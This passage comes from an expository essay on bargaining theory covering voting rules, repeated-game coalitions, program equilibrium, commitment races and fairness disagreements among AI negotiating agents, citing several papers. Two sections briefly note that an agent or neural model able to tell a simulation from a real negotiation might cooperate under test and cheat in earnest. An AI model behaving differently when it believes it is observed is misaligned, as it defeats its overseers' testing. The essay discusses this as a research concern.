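Under any rule short of unanimity, agreement is immediate in every row. If ten agents need only nine votes, the proposer can leave out whichever responder demands most, so responders compete to demand less rather than more. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* proves that under such rules every stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which agents ignore past rounds, is efficient.

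Frequent meetings can limit the damage from unanimity. Suppose three agents can meet almost continuously, each finds a loophole once a year on average, and they discount the future at 3 per cent a year. If they wait for one loophole, they lose only about 1.5 per cent of the value. In practice, meetings can be much rarer. Global climate conferences take place once a year, and European summits of all heads of state take place about every six months.

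### The price for the minority

Majority rule is fast because it allows a majority to exclude other agents. In the three-agent example, one agent gets nothing. Unanimity guarantees each agent at least what it could get by refusing, and the working paper deliberately leaves the harm of losing that protection out of its comparison.

Before the draw, majority rule is better for agents with linear utility, since it is worth 0.333 to each, while unanimity with extreme demands is worth 0.283. Agents with a = 0.5 might choose unanimity. Without commitments, unanimity is worth 0.572 to them and majority rule only 0.438, so delay would have to reduce the value of unanimity by nearly a quarter before they preferred majority rule.

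The comparison also assumes that every agent is equally likely to be in the majority. In a group with a permanent minority, the same agents may lose every vote. For example, two agents who both want x = 1 on the policy line can impose it on the third each time.

### Using repetition to split coalitions

Repeated dealings can protect an equal division, but the punishment for breaking it must deter groups as well as individuals. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with three people, only two of whom can share a room. Each month, Ann gets 3 from living with Bella and 2 from living with Carol. Bella gets 3 with Carol and 2 with Ann. Carol gets 3 with Ann and 2 with Bella. Anyone left alone gets 1.

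No pairing is stable if Ann, Bella and Carol choose only once. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together. If they choose every month, they can agree that after such a move Ann and Carol will share from then on, leaving Bella alone. By moving, Bella would get 3 once and 1 afterwards instead of a steady 2, so she stays with Ann if δ is at least 1/2. Carol would still like to move, but she can't without Bella.

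The same idea can support an equal division of the dollar. Suppose the agents plan to take a third each in every period. If two of them instead split the whole dollar between themselves, the one who took less gets nothing from then on, and the other two split the dollar evenly. With δ = 0.9, the agent who took less would get an average of at most 0.05 by deviating, compared with 0.333 from the equal division.

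If agent 1 is being punished, it could offer agent 2 the whole dollar for one period in return for help in overturning the arrangement, but agent 2 would then become the one who gets nothing. Accepting the bribe would be worth 0.1 to agent 2, while refusing is worth 0.5. The punishment scheme works for any δ of at least 1/2, and no pair wants to cancel the punishment at any stage.

A threat to leave all three agents with nothing after a breach would fail, because any two of them could take the dollar instead of carrying out the threat. Ali and Liu write that a coalition can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. A good punishment therefore harms one member and rewards another.

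Secret payments can restore the coalition. Suppose agent 1, while being punished, secretly pays agent 2 $4.20 out of savings, and agent 2 takes the whole dollar in that period. Agent 2 then becomes the target, but its average payoff is 0.52 instead of 0.5. Agent 1 receives half of every later dollar, so its average payoff is 0.03 instead of 0. Both gain, so the threat against agent 1 is no longer credible. If everyone could see the payment, the plan could be for agent 1's punishment to continue, and agent 1 would have spent the $4.20 for nothing.

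Ali and Liu find the same pattern when some agents have a veto. In a single negotiation, the veto players get everything in any core outcome. For instance, if agent 1 has a veto and needs one partner, agents 2 and 3 can't protect even a small share, because agent 1 can always join with one of them to take the other's. Repeated negotiation can support a more equal division, but secret side payments undermine it.

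The scheme for dividing the dollar shows how this can work. The only effect of giving agent 1 a veto is that agents 2 and 3 can no longer break the deal without agent 1's consent. Agent 1 could block a division that leaves it with nothing, but it would still get nothing in that period, and the punishment would continue. In Nunnari's model, by contrast, the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, because each gain carries over into the next status quo.

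### When agents refrain from using a veto

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no member blocks it. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) ask when the prospect of future cooperation can lead a member not to block a proposal it dislikes.

Suppose a member gains b when a decision passes and s when it vetoes a proposal it dislikes. If s is greater than b and the same proposal returns in every round, the member will not stand aside permanently, however patient it is. It can get s in every round by vetoing, whatever the others do, so they have no way to punish it for vetoing.

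A changing agenda gives them one. Suppose two members take turns being the one that a proposal hurts. A member that vetoes today can expect the other to veto tomorrow's proposal, which would have helped it. Standing aside is then worthwhile if

b(1 + β) ≥ s,

where β is the discount factor multiplied by the chance that the relationship continues. If b = 1 and s = 1.5, β must be at least 0.5. If s is 2 or more, no β below 1 is enough. With three members taking turns, the left side becomes b(1 + β + β²), because each member has two favourable proposals to look forward to. The required β for s = 1.5 falls to 0.37, and even s = 2.5 becomes sustainable at a β of about 0.82.

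Adding members helps here only because they bring more favourable proposals in the future. On a single proposal, it makes restraint harder, because a member gains nothing by standing aside if someone else vetoes anyway. Suppose passage is worth twice as much as a veto. With two members, each stands aside if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. With 29 members, the number in the Antarctic Treaty's consultative group, each must think that each of the others is nearly 98 per cent likely to stand aside.

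Letting members moderate their proposals can also weaken restraint. In another version of the model, two members take turns proposing, and a proposal of strength x raises the proposer's payoff by x and lowers the other member's by x. Vetoing a proposal lowers the responder's payoff by 0.5. With δ = 0.8, the responder would accept a strength of up to 0.9 if only empty proposals passed after a veto. But a proposer who is supposed to make an empty proposal can offer 0.5 instead, and the other member will accept it. The threat of empty proposals therefore fails, though the two can still agree on proposals of strength 0.5 in every round. A rule that allows only the original demand or an empty proposal would preserve the threat.

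### Frequent agreement in simulations

van Elteren and Kleshnina also simulated pairs of learning programs that took turns making a modest or a demanding proposal. The programs learned from their payoffs over two million rounds, with 1,000 pairs in each of 207 settings. Afterwards, van Elteren and Kleshnina worked out the rule that each program had come to follow and checked whether either could gain by departing from it, including in situations that rarely arose.

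In one setting with a long expected future, the programs agreed in 95.1 per cent of the final rounds. In 88.9 per cent of the pairs, neither program could gain by deviating during normal play, but only 0.3 per cent of pairs passed the full check. Most of the weaknesses were in how the programs handled disputes, which had become so rare that the programs had little experience of them. A long record of agreement may therefore be weak evidence of what would happen after a breach.

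The size of the gap depends on the learning procedure. Programs that began with optimistic expectations agreed less often, in 76.6 per cent of rounds, but 38 to 39 per cent of pairs passed the full check. Extending the training of 100 of the original pairs to 200 million rounds raised their pass rate to 26 per cent. A failed check shows that a program has something to gain somewhere, not that agreement will collapse. The main simulations had two members and only two possible proposals, and their payoffs don't represent any real institution. In exploratory runs with 29 members, programs that started without knowledge passed few proposals, while groups that started with a suitable strategy passed all of them in the final rounds.

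Records of the Antarctic Treaty meetings fit the idea that consensus favours small changes to existing deals. In 2025, for example, China co-sponsored a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while still opposing special protection for the species. Members adopted 80 per cent of proposals to revise an existing arrangement at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38 per cent of proposals for something new. Among proposals with enough follow-up, the adoption rates within two meetings were closer, at 97 and 83 per cent. Many revisions are routine reviews that the treaty system requires, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the veto.

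## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

An agent that commits to an extreme demand gains only if the other side gives way. Promising to keep to the midpoint as long as the other agent does too is less risky, because the agent can still fight back against an extreme demand. But conditional promises can protect a very uneven deal as well as an even one.

### Kinds of commitment device

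Dafoe and colleagues classify commitment devices in two ways. A device is unilateral if one agent can use it alone and multilateral if others have to consent. It is unconditional if it fixes what the agent will do, and conditional if this depends on events or on what others do. These are examples of each combination:

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | A large firm adopts a technical standard | A shop promises to match any competitor's price |
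| Multilateral | Two firms sign a contract for one delivery at a fixed price | An insurer and a homeowner sign a policy that pays out only after a fire |

Unilateral conditional commitments are usually the hardest to construct, because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Several of them can together form a joint agreement. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

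Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Other commitments are compatible but don't determine the outcome. If two agents in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's action, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both cheat.

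To solve this, Kalai and colleagues propose letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of on its resulting action. In their example, a divorcing couple can hire lawyers who know each other's reputations. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Once both spouses have chosen their lawyers, the outcome is clear, and neither spouse can gain by replacing a flexible lawyer with a tough one.

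### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea to software in 2004. In his model of program equilibrium, two agents simultaneously submit programs, and each program can read the other's text before choosing an action.

Suppose each agent either keeps to the midpoint or fights for its favourite extreme. With a = 0.5, the midpoint is worth 0.707 to each. If only one agent fights, it gets its extreme. If both fight, each expects 0.4, as in the earlier examples. The payoffs are:

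| | Agent 2 keeps to the midpoint | Agent 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps to the midpoint | 0.707, 0.707 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 fights | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Without programs, both agents fight, because fighting is better for each whatever the other does. Now let both submit this program:

```
If the other program's text is the same as mine:
    keep to the midpoint
Otherwise:
    fight
```

The texts match, so each agent gets 0.707. If agent 1 submits anything else, agent 2's program fights, and agent 1 gets 0.4 by fighting back or 0 by keeping to the midpoint. Agent 2 faces the same choice, so neither gains by changing its program. (Two programs that always fight are an equilibrium too.)

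This program is easy to check but very rigid. It would fight a program that differed only in a comment or a spelling. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant one, which DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe and build on. Adapted to the midpoint, it works like this:

```
With probability 5 per cent:
    keep to the midpoint
Otherwise:
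    run the other program against me and do what it does
```

Two copies of this program run each other in a chain of simulations. The chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one copy chooses the midpoint without running another simulation, and all the others then make the same choice. The program nearly always fights an opponent that always fights. That opponent's expected payoff is 0.43, far less than the 0.707 it would get from the midpoint.

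If the agents have linear utility, the program's 5 per cent chance of cooperating unconditionally makes it slightly exploitable. An opponent that always keeps to the midpoint gets 0.5, while one that fights at random 13 per cent of the time gets 0.502 on average. With a = 0.5, fighting at random, at any rate, does no better than always keeping to the midpoint.

The two programs fail to compromise with each other. The rigid program fights because the other program's text is unfamiliar, and the copying program nearly always fights too. Each would have kept to the midpoint with a copy of itself, so a shared aim of compromising isn't enough if the programs check for it in different ways.

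### What conditional commitments make possible

Kalai and colleagues prove a general result for two agents who know each other's payoffs and choose from a finite number of actions. For any such game, there is a single set of commitment devices that can support, in equilibrium, every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions:

- The agents can produce these payoffs by coordinating their actions, with a shared lottery if necessary.
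- Each agent gets at least its min-max payoff, which is the most it can get when the other does everything possible to hold it down.

Game theorists call such results folk theorems. Patient agents can reach the same payoffs by playing the game repeatedly, but here the agents play only once.

The commitment devices must respond to each other and carry out what they specify, but an agent may play the original game without using one. The other side's device can't detect which action that agent then chooses. The option not to commit guarantees each agent its min-max payoff, so no equilibrium can give it less.

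The theorem also covers disputes without a middle option. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each either fight for a prize or give it up. An agent that fights alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give up the prize. With an even lottery over who gives it up, each agent can expect 5, while an agent that refuses the lottery and fights gets only 2.

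Tennenholtz's earlier theorem covered only payoffs that agents can reach by randomising independently. In this game, independent randomising gives the agents at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both relinquish.

The agents can hold the lottery without a trusted third party. Each device submits a number between 0 and 1, and the part of their sum after the decimal point decides the result. If agent 1's device submits 0.8 and agent 2's submits 0.7, the result is 0.5. As long as one agent picks its number at random, the other can't influence the odds. The devices also carry out the result, so the loser can't choose to fight after seeing it.

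### From choosing a policy to choosing a program

The rigid program would work equally well with a policy other than the midpoint. Suppose each agent can keep to any policy or fight, and two agents that keep to different policies end up fighting. A policy can then be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least as much as fighting would. The table shows which policies qualify.

| Value of a fight to each agent | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
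|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.4 to 0.6 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.447 to 0.553 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.316 to 0.684 |

A more destructive fight deters agents from leaving the midpoint, but it also deters them from leaving a deal close to either extreme. Agents with diminishing returns value the midpoint most, but they will also stick to the widest range of deals, because even a small share is worth more to them than a fight.

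Opposed agents therefore still disagree, but now about which program to submit. If agent 1's program requires 0.7 and agent 2's requires 0.4, they fight, although both prefer either policy to fighting. A more flexible program would avoid the fight, but the other agent could exploit it. If agent 2's program accepts anything up to 0.83, agent 1 does best to demand 0.83.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with many possible contracts, where a contract takes effect only if both sign it. The two would probably pick different contracts without talking, but would be fairly likely to agree if they talked first. For opposed agents, though, that conversation is ordinary bargaining again. Another problem is that the agents may submit programs built on different ideas of fairness.

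### The race to commit first

Tennenholtz's agents submit their programs at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that agents able to bind themselves may instead end up in a commitment race, in which each tries to commit first.

Suppose a = 0.5 and a fight is worth 0.4 to each agent. If agent 1 visibly binds itself to x = 0.83, agent 2 gets 0.412 by accepting and 0.4 by fighting, so it accepts. Agent 1 then gets 0.911 instead of the 0.707 it would get at the midpoint. Agent 2 can prevent this only by binding itself before it learns what agent 1 has done, because afterwards it would prefer to give in.

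How much an agent thinks before committing matters, as well as when it commits. An agent that can predict the other's commitment is in much the same position as one that has seen it, so it may do better not to predict it. Each agent then has a reason to commit while it still knows little about the other side, the available deals or even its own interests. If both commit to extreme demands in this way, they fight and get 0.4 each.

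An agent could try to remove the reward for committing first. For example, it could adopt a policy of refusing anything above x = 0.5, no matter when the other side made its demand. An opponent that knows this gains nothing by demanding first. But the policy is itself a commitment, and the agent has to adopt it before the opponent makes an irrevocable demand. It also fails against an opponent that committed without considering that agents might have such policies.

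An agent can also reduce the danger with a conditional commitment, binding itself early to keep to the midpoint if the other side does and to fight otherwise. Anyone who reads this commitment before choosing does best to keep to the midpoint, so early commitment doesn't have to lead to an extreme. Conditions help agents avoid accidental fights, but they don't determine who gets the better deal, because a greedier agent can just as easily make the same kind of commitment about x = 0.83.

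The argument also assumes that an agent can make its commitment irrevocable and visible very quickly. If proving the commitment takes time, the other side can respond before it takes effect. The principals could delay giving their agents the power to bind themselves until the agents have exchanged information. This removes the race to commit first only if both principals wait, and each may suspect the other of starting early.

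### Revealing information on conditions

Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs. If they don't, each agent's program can still read the other's, but the agents may not know which deals are efficient. DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that determine, based on the other side's device, both how an agent acts and whether it reveals its private information.

With these commitment devices, agents can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each agent, given what it knows about itself, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. They can therefore reach every efficient outcome that meets this condition.

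Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem for agents that can't verify each other's information. In her setting, the outcome must also give no agent a reason to lie about itself, and the earlier examples of hidden preferences show that this requirement can make efficiency impossible. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop it because their agents may stay silent but can't present false information as verified.

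Suppose the couple choosing a restaurant have middle values of 0.3 and 0.8. If these values are hidden and either agent can insist on a fair toss, the best rule picks the English restaurant only when the values sum to more than 1.25, so it rejects the compromise here. If the couple could verify the values, they could agree on a 70 per cent chance of the English restaurant and a 30 per cent chance of the Italian one. That lottery is worth 0.51 to agent 1 and 0.56 to agent 2, so both prefer it to the toss. People can't prove how much they like English food, but a program might be able to prove which numbers its principal gave it.

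### When revelation needs a condition

Often an agent is willing to reveal its information without conditions. A strong country that can safely prove its strength will do so to get a better offer. Silence then suggests weakness, so the other side learns the truth either way.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case in which a country can't prove its strength without also revealing where it is vulnerable. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is weak or strong, or where it is vulnerable. Inspectors would learn both.

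For example, suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and war costs each side 0.1. If country 1 thinks country 2 is less than 60 per cent likely to be strong, it offers only 0.2, the least a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 rejects this and goes to war, which is worth 0.5 to it and 0.3 to country 1. Country 2 could try to avoid war by admitting inspectors, but country 1 would then attack the weak point.

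With conditional revelation, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device guarantees an offer of 0.6 to a strong opponent and rules out the attack. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 and country 1 gets 0.4, so each gains 0.1 compared with war. Neither country would be worse off than in a war if a strong country 2 got any share from 0.5 to 0.7, so they may still disagree about the terms.

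If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it wouldn't need the condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect software agents to lack this option, because an agent may be able to prove something about itself only by sharing its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, which could show an opponent how to exploit it.

They also extend Oesterheld's copying program to private information. Their version reveals its information if the other programs reveal theirs and act as agreed. All copies share a source of random numbers, so they stop simulating each other at the same point. The programs must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that could do so might cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real interaction. A cheater can still gain slightly from the occasional unconditional disclosure, so this is only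 an approximate equilibrium.

### Learning to accept a joint plan

Agents may also be able to make conditional commitments without seeing each other's code. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents on games in which each step has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees the combined plan and decides whether to commit to it.
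3. If all commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes.

The agents learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. Zhu and colleagues had each agent calculate how a change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, whereas many learning methods treat other agents as part of the environment. In one version, training also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no deal.

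They compared this method with independent learners, agents that could agree on payments to one another, and agents advised by a mediator that aimed for the highest total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using the method learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to cheat when there was no joint commitment. The independent learners and the agents with payments ended in mutual cheating. One version of the mediator came second, and the other settled on neither mutual cooperation nor mutual cheating.

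In a second game, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four squares. Each gained by moving towards the other's starting point but lost twice as much when the other did the same, so if both crossed the row, each lost 3 per step. The agents with commitments learned to stay at their own ends, for a total reward of zero, but the other methods did not.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a game between agents who want opposite extremes. If the agents choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other loses 1. If they choose the same action, both get 0. No plan for a single step benefits both, so committing to one step at a time doesn't help. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step. The other methods did much worse over the 16 steps.

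### High agreement, unequal shares

In another test, groups of agents decided whether to contribute to a common pool that multiplied contributions by 1.5. The table compares the reported total payoffs with the maximum possible if the agents share the pool equally.

| Agents | Joint plans accepted | Total payoff | Maximum if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
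| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well because agreement stays above 99 per cent, but the groups of five and ten fall well short of the maximum total. The total for five agents is almost exactly the 2.0 that four contributors and one free rider would produce. With that split, the free rider would get 1.2 and each contributor only 0.2, while an equal plan would give everyone 0.5. The contributors still accept because 0.2 is better than nothing. Learning agents can therefore settle on a very uneven deal even when they almost always agree.

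These agents don't have to read each other's programs, but they rely on an environment that always carries out accepted plans. They also propose fixed actions, so they can't offer each other a lottery. Training took 4 hours with two agents and 32 hours with ten.

### Forgetting as a commitment

A device that erases information could make some disclosures safer. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can credibly promise to forget. For example, two generals could inspect each other's forces, negotiate based on what they saw, and then forget it completely, so neither could use it to plan an attack.

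Schlegel and Sun think a software agent could examine a secret, report only whether it accepts a deal, and delete the rest, which people can't do. The agent would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which code is running there.

The proposal assumes that the hardware does not leak the information it holds and that the agent has no copy elsewhere. Researchers have extracted information from such systems by timing memory use and by exploiting the way processors run instructions in advance. Careful design can reduce these leaks. The other side must also be able to see that the agent has chosen to forget.

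Forgetting can also support an extreme demand. In one example, a carpet is worth $12,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to a seller. The buyer offers $4,000, the seller asks for $10,000, and either might be an obstinate type. In Abreu and Gul's war of attrition, each rational side expects to gain only $2,000, because delay destroys the rest of the gains from trade.

Now suppose only the buyer can keep forgetting how long the talks have lasted. The seller then can't build a reputation by refusing, because the buyer doesn't remember the refusals. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the seller gives way and the buyer pays $4,000. The two sides agree without delay, but the buyer gets $8,000 of the $10,000 surplus. The paper doesn't examine what happens if both sides can forget. Two such agents might hold out against each other indefinitely, since neither would learn anything from the other's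 refusals.

### What a program has to prove

Program equilibrium requires that the program an agent shows is the one that later acts. If the agent's owner can replace the code after inspection, a commitment to the midpoint is no more binding than an ordinary promise. Trusted hardware can help by proving which code is running at the time of the deal, but it can't stop the owner from fighting for the extreme in person or through a second agent.

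Neural networks pose a further problem, because nobody can reliably predict their behavior from their parameters. A digital fingerprint can prove that a model is the one the other side tested earlier, but not how it will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. Running the model in simulations provides some evidence, but it may behave differently if it can distinguish a simulation from a real negotiation.

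The agents could instead give control of the disputed resource to a short program that both sides can understand, and use the neural networks only to negotiate its terms. Then neither side has to predict the other's model to trust the deal. But this works only for things a program can control, such as a payment held in escrow or access to a computer, and not for a promise to keep an army behind a border.

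## Agents that disagree about what is fair

Two agents who both want a compromise can still fight if each insists on a different one. With a1 = 0.5 and a2 = 1, the product rule selects x = 0.333 and the equal-ratio rule selects x = 0.382. Both rules are based on reasonable axioms. If one agent accepts only x = 0.333 and the other accepts only x = 0.382, they get nothing.

### Cooperative agents that fail with strangers

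Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in learning agents. In their simplest game, two agents each choose B or S at the same moment:

| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents gain by choosing the same option, but agent 1 prefers B and agent 2 prefers S. B gives the higher total payoff, while S gives more to the agent that gets less. A fair coin toss between B and S gives agent 1 an average of 3 and agent 2 an average of 1.5, and both the product rule and the equal-ratio rule select it. If the matching outcomes were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, every impartial principle would select the coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some demands, such as insisting on (1, 11) when (15, 10) is available.

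Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two learning methods. LOLA makes each agent consider how its behaviour affects what the other learns. The second method trains an agent to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and to punish a partner that departs from it. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as if two companies had each built a negotiator without consulting the other.

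In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the B-or-S game and an uneven version of the coin game, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they pursued different measures. In the uneven coin game, some agents also mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

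As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of welfare measures it would accept. If an agent sees its partner following a different measure, it picks again from its own list. It punishes only behaviour it recognises as cheating. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no measure in common.

The drawback is that others can exploit a flexible agent. Suppose two flexible agents end up at B or S equally often, and ignore the rounds they lose before they match. The principals then face this choice:

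| | Agent 2 accepts B or S | Agent 2 accepts only S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts B or S | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1 accepts only B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal does better with an inflexible agent if the other's agent is flexible. The disagreement about fairness then becomes a contest over who can commit, like the one in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. Real principals would also have to do without some of the experiment's simplifications. Its agents knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers had written the lists for them.

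### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

An agent can accept some unfair offers without rewarding greed if it refuses others at random. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes such a rule for two people dividing $10, where a proposer makes one offer and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than $5.

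Yudkowsky's formula for an offer of q dollars below $5 is

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01,

where p is the probability of accepting. The exponent is slightly above 1 so that a greedier proposer does slightly worse, not just equally well.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Surplus lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
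| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

If the responder thinks the proposer deserves f and the proposer asks for g more, the two lose about g/(f + g) of the surplus on average, so the first dollar of disagreement adds the most to the loss. Both sides bear part of it. At an offer of $4, the proposer expects $4.99 and the responder expects $3.33, instead of the $6 and $4 they would get if the responder always accepted.

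Whether the responder's sacrifice is worthwhile depends on why the offer is low. One proposer may believe that $6 is its fair share and offer $4 whatever the responder does. Another may know the responder's rule and choose whichever whole-dollar offer of at least $1 earns it the most. The table gives the payoffs, with the proposer's first.

| Responder's rule | Sincere proposer | Calculating proposer |
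|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $6, $4 | $9, $1 |
| Refuse everything below $5 | $0, $0 | $5, $5 |
| Yudkowsky's rule | $4.99, $3.33 | $5, $5 |

Against both kinds of proposer, the responder does at least as well with Yudkowsky's rule as with flat refusal. Accepting everything does better only if more than about 86 per cent of proposers are sincere, and a responder known to accept everything gives proposers a reason to become calculating.

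The rule penalizes greed only slightly, so a proposer who can't tell responders apart gains by offering $4 if more than about 1 in 100 of them accept any offer. Yudkowsky suggests this may explain why people are harsher than the rule. In one study he cites, people accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers, close to the rate his rule gives, but only 45 per cent of $3 offers and 27 per cent of $2 offers.

One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about the rule, objects that whoever commits first still has the advantage. If a proposer has irrevocably offered $2 before learning about the rule, the responder loses $0.76 on average by following it. Accepting this loss makes sense only if the responder's policy influences other proposers, or if this proposer could have predicted that policy.

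Another reader asks why a responder should demand only half when it could announce that it will refuse anything below $9. Yudkowsky answers that the proposer should apply the same rule in reverse and offer $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, so the responder expects less than $5. But this answer assumes that the proposer considers half fair. If both sides thought the responder deserved $7, the same rules would protect that division equally well.

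### From one rule to many games

Yudkowsky proposed the underlying principle in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than under the bargain it considers fair. Suppose each agent gets 8 without a deal. Agent 1 thinks that (12, 12) is fair, and agent 2 thinks that (11, 13) is. Agent 1 should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward agent 2 for its view of fairness. But both can accept (10, 11), because each gets less than it would under the other's idea of a fair deal.

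In a comment, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves, which yields (11, 12) and wastes less. Under this rule, agent 2's claim determines only agent 1's payoff, so another commenter objected that agent 2 could hurt agent 1 without lowering its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's version, an agent that makes such a claim lowers its own payoff too. He offered this version after Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can be efficient and also give agents no incentive to lie about their utilities, so some waste is unavoidable if the solution is to discourage lying.

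*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends the principle to games with any number of agents. Each agent has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, though the set can include outcomes in which it exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is efficient among those in every agent's fair set.

This works only if the fair sets overlap. The post proves that they do if each agent's set meets three conditions:

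- Whatever the others do, the agent has at least one reply that leaves it unexploited.
- Any random mixture of two such replies also leaves it unexploited.
- These replies don't change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some outcome has every agent replying acceptably to all the others, and that this outcome lies in every fair set. To find an efficient outcome, the proof takes the mutually fair outcomes that are best for agent 1, keeps those of them that are best for agent 2, and continues through the remaining agents.

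Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each agent's only condition is that the other doesn't get more than it does, the procedure leads to full cooperation, and each agent gets 1.

Now suppose each agent thinks it needs to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. To discourage overreaching, it wants the other's payoff to drop 0.1 further below 0.8 for every unit its own falls short of 1.1. In the best outcome both accept, each cooperates about 77 per cent of the time and gets 0.77. Doubling the bias, so that each thinks 80 per cent is enough, doubles the loss and leaves both with only 0.53.

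The theorem guarantees an outcome that is efficient among the mutually fair ones, but that outcome may be far from efficient overall. Several outcomes can also meet this condition. If one agent considers any outcome fair as long as that agent itself cooperates, the procedure doesn't determine how much the other has to cooperate in return.

### Making conflict less costly

Under Yudkowsky's rule, agents sacrifice some of the surplus to protect the terms of agreement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for ways to reduce the damage from conflict without changing the terms. In their example, two countries want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each leaves the decision to a delegate, who chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to arm. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both delegates choose to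 arm. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries could instead tell their delegates to come unarmed but to treat an unarmed clash of demands as if it were a war. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs, where an unarmed clash is a stand-off worth 0.4 to each country.

| Delegates' choices | Countries' payoffs, old instructions | Countries' payoffs, new instructions | Payoffs the delegates act on, new instructions |
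|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only delegate 1 demands | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Only delegate 2 demands | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Both demand | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

The delegates act on the same payoffs as before, so they should demand and yield exactly as they would have with armies. The only change is that if they clash, the countries get 0.4 each instead of 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because neither country can end up worse off, however the delegates play.

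For example, in one equilibrium each delegate demands the desert 60 per cent of the time, so they clash 36 per cent of the time. Each country's expected payoff is 0.32 under the old instructions and 0.464 under the new ones.

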